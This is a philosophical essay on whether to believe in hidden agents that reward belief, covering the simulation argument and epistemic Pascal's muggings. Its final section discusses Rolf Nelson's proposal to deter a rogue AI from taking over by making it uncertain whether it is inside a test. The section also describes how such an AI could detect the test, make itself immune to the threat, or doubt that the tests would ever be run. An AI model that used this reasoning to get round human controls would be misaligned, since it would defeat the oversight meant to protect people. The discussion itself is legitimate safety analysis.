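A policy of refusing threats doesn't tell you to turn down a hidden agent's promise of a reward. Yudkowsky's version of the policy explicitly allows beneficial trades. But rewarding people can't change what they believed in the past any more than punishing them can. An agent that wanted only to be believed in would do best if you trusted it to pay and it then kept the reward.

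You could rely on the reward if you knew the agent's reasoning as well as Alice knows Bob's, but you can't know a perfectly hidden agent that well. You would have the same evidence, and make the same decision, whether or not its policy was to reward you. So if its only purpose is to get people to believe in it, it has no reason to reward them.

That leaves agents that reward belief for its own sake, perhaps because they admire it. The argument about incentives doesn't rule them out, but it removes one of the few motives that seemed to explain why a hidden agent would reward belief, so your credence in the hidden rewarder should fall.

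### Simulators and premise 1

So far, the main defence of a positive credence in the hidden rewarder has been regularity, which says only that we shouldn't rule out what is possible. The simulation argument claims to give us actual evidence for one sort of hidden agent. Bostrom (2025), in *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, says that at least one of these claims must be true:

- Humanity is very likely to go extinct before reaching a "posthuman" stage of advanced technology.
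- Posthuman civilisations are extremely unlikely to run many simulations of their own history.
- We are almost certainly living in a computer simulation.

The argument assumes that a simulated brain could be conscious. In *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science*, Greene (2018) conservatively estimates that a single future computer could simulate all of human history a million times every second. If advanced civilisations survive and run such simulations, simulated people with experiences like ours should vastly outnumber unsimulated people with such experiences. If 999 out of every 1,000 people with experiences like yours are simulated, and you have no evidence about which group you belong to, your credence that you are simulated should be 99.9%.

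Greene contrasts the simulation argument with traditional sceptical arguments, such as the one that you might be a brain in a vat. There, the sceptic points out that a hypothesis might be true and challenges you to show that it is false, which gives you no reason to believe it. The simulation argument instead starts from ordinary beliefs about what computers can do and how civilisations develop, so evidence can change its result. In one of Bostrom's examples, discovering a danger that destroys nearly every advanced civilisation would make it less likely that we are simulated.

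Philosophers disagree about how likely the simulation hypothesis is. Bostrom gives it a "substantial probability" but generally avoids naming a number. According to Greene, Bostrom's advice to divide our confidence among the three claims suggests about one chance in three. In *Let's Hope We're Not Living in a Simulation*, Schwitzgebel (2024) puts his own credence between 0.1% and 1% and reports that David Chalmers puts the chance at 25% or more. Even the lowest of these figures is a thousand times the one-in-a-million credence in the basic sum.

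But these are probabilities that somebody is simulating us, and the wager needs a simulator that rewards belief without evidence. Suppose one simulator in 100,000 does so. A reward of a billion units then has an expected value of 2,500 units at Chalmers's 25%, and 10 units at a credence of 0.1%. Both are more than the 1 unit you lose by believing. But if another one in 100,000 would give the same reward for withholding belief, the expected rewards cancel in both cases, and believing leaves you 1 unit worse off. Showing that simulators are likely therefore does little to support the wager unless we also know what they reward.

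Anyone convinced by the simulation argument believes in simulators because of evidence, which might disqualify them from a reward for believing without it. They could still qualify if the required belief were that the simulators reward believers, since the simulation argument provides no evidence of that.

### Why simulators might stay hidden

Simulators could probably hide very well. Bostrom points out that they could prevent anomalies or edit the memories of anyone who noticed one. They could also simulate distant or microscopic objects only when somebody looked at them. Reports of glitches are weak evidence of a simulation, because we would expect hallucinations, mistakes and fraud to produce such reports anyway.

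Bostrom says simulators could reveal themselves, for example by making a window appear that says we live in a simulation. We have never seen such a window, but that is evidence only against simulators who would show us one.

Simulators might also have a clearer motive for hiding than the hidden rewarder has. If they were studying how unsimulated civilisations develop, they might shut the simulation down if we found experimental proof that we were simulated, because our history would no longer resemble those they wanted to understand. Bostrom thinks we should probably avoid experiments that could give us clear evidence either way. He doesn't think the simulation argument itself carries this risk, since people in unsimulated civilisations would think of it too.

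This motive explains why the simulators would hide, but not why they would reward belief. Researchers studying ordinary human behaviour would have no obvious reason to reward people for believing in hidden agents, and a reward that people knew about might spoil their results.

### What would simulators want?

Bostrom allows that simulators might reward people for how they behave, perhaps by giving them an afterlife in another simulation. The simulators might apply familiar moral or religious standards, which he thinks is slightly more credible because they may be descended from people who held such standards. He stresses that they would still be natural beings, limited by the laws of their own world and possibly finite.

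Greene predicts what simulators might want from what people want now, and suggests research and entertainment as likely purposes. But he also notes that people with far more advanced technology might want radically different things, and might find simulating their ancestors boring or immoral. Even if we knew simulators were doing research, we wouldn't know whether they ever rewarded anyone, or for what.

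Schwitzgebel looks for evidence of what simulators would be like in the world they would have made. That world contains a great deal of suffering that they could apparently have prevented with small, almost undetectable changes. He concludes that simulators would probably be cruel or indifferent, unless they had surprisingly little control over the simulation. A simulator might be an adolescent playing a game, for example, or a scientist who sees us as laboratory animals.

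This is some evidence against generous simulators, though they might make up for people's suffering afterwards or have reasons we can't see. But if we can't infer their goals from how they treat us now, we have even less basis for predicting that they will give a billion units to people who believe without evidence. A cruel simulator might enjoy promising a reward and withholding it.

Schwitzgebel also warns that our simulation might be small or brief. It could contain only one city, or have started a few minutes ago with our memories already in place. One reply is that most simulated people would live in large simulations. If there were a million simulations of a single person and one of a planet with a billion people, you would be a thousand times more likely to be on the planet. Schwitzgebel accepts this reasoning but thinks large simulations might take too many resources to run often.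 Simulators who delete people after a few minutes may not plan to reward them.

Bostrom thinks that if we are in a simulation, we should behave roughly as we would otherwise. The economist Robin Hanson has proposed ways of adapting to life in a simulation, but Bostrom finds Hanson's reasons weak and thinks other considerations partly offset them.

### Epistemic Pascal's muggings

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith finds a problem in the simulation argument that resembles Pascal's mugging. He starts by questioning the step from "most people like us are simulated" to "we are probably simulated". Suppose you expect our descendants to run billions of simulations of the past, but none with a person who has exactly the books on your shelf. You can see those books, so you seem to know you aren't one of the simulated people you expect them to create.

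Carlsmith thinks the argument can survive this objection if it relies on priors. Before looking at your shelf, you had no reason to expect those books to appear in the original world rather than in any one of the simulations, so you should take seriously the possibility that your own world is a simulation. The argument then depends on how you compare possible worlds, and large numbers can dominate the comparison.

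Suppose you know that one real planet simulates 1,000 others. Something about your planet makes you think it is ten times as likely to be the real one as to be any particular simulation. Because there are 1,000 simulations, the odds are still 100 to 1 that you are in one of them.

So far, this is ordinary probability, but Carlsmith worries about extending it to worlds that contain very different numbers of people. Suppose all our evidence counts against simulations. It suggests that computers can never be powerful enough to run them, that the world's government has banned them, and that an asteroid is about to destroy the Earth. This might all be true, or an advanced civilisation might be running 10³⁰ simulations in which it all appears to be true.

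Even if the story about the civilisation starts out 10¹⁸ times less probable, multiplying its probability by the number of simulated worlds that match your evidence makes the odds favour it by 10¹² to 1. New evidence against simulations wouldn't help, because the story could include simulations of people who had that evidence. Carlsmith calls this an "epistemic Pascal's mugging". The huge number increases the probability here, whereas in the usual mugging it increases the stakes.

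You don't have to accept the result. The standard simulation argument avoids comparing worlds that contain different numbers of people, and you could give the story about 10³⁰ simulations a much lower prior. Carlsmith doesn't claim to have settled how low that prior should be. Like the leverage penalty, a lower prior would stop a hypothesis from winning just because it involves large numbers, but we would need a better reason for it than disliking the conclusion.

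A story about simulated copies can be used to support either believing or withholding belief. A defender of the hidden rewarder could describe a simulator who runs 10³⁰ copies of people considering this wager and rewards the ones who believe. If each copy counted in the story's favour, the story would have a higher probability as well as a large promised reward. But anyone could describe a simulator who runs just as many copies and rewards the ones who withhold belief.

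### Nelson's proposal

People might also be able to use this kind of uncertainty to influence an AI. Rolf Nelson proposed using it to deter a rogue AI, one that has escaped human control and might harm us. *Message to Any Future AI* calls the idea "Rolf Nelson's attack" and describes a friendly AI that tests all possible young rogue AIs. A rogue AI would have to consider that its apparent chance to take over the world might be one of these tests, and that it might do better by sparing us.

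In this version the AI faces the wager, and the hidden agents are people or a friendly AI built by people. We can test it by the five premises:

- Positive probability: The AI would know that people had thought of testing AIs in simulations and might have the technology to do so. This is better evidence than anyone has for the hidden rewarder.
- Silence: A test that looked exactly like the real world would contain no sign that it was a test. But deceiving a superintelligence might be very hard, and any detectable difference would tell it when it was safe to misbehave.
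- Rivals: Other simulators might reward an AI for taking over. The AI would need some reason to think that tests of kindness were more common.
- Responding to the reward: The AI would only have to spare people. It wouldn't have to believe that it was in a simulation.
- Expected utility: The AI would have to care about the reward and be willing to act on a chance of receiving it.

The probability that the AI is in a test needn't be tiny. Suppose the AI puts it at 1%, and passing would give it something worth 1,000 times what it gives up by sparing us. Its expected reward is then ten times what it gives up. Leaving the Earth alone might be a small sacrifice for an AI that could use the resources of the rest of the solar system.

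The AI might also modify itself to ignore such threats before it looked at the outside world, so that nobody would gain by making them. If the testers expected this, they might give up, or commit to running the tests anyway in the hope of discouraging the modification. Each side would be trying to commit first. Offering the AI a reward for sparing people might avoid some of this conflict, because the AI would have less reason to make itself ignore an offer that could benefit it.

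The testers have the same problem as Roko's AI. If people succeed in building a friendly AI, they no longer need to deter the rogue AI that might have existed instead, and running the simulations would use up resources. A rogue AI could work this out and doubt that anyone would run them. It would need evidence that the people who promised the tests, or the AI they built, would carry them out even after the danger had passed.
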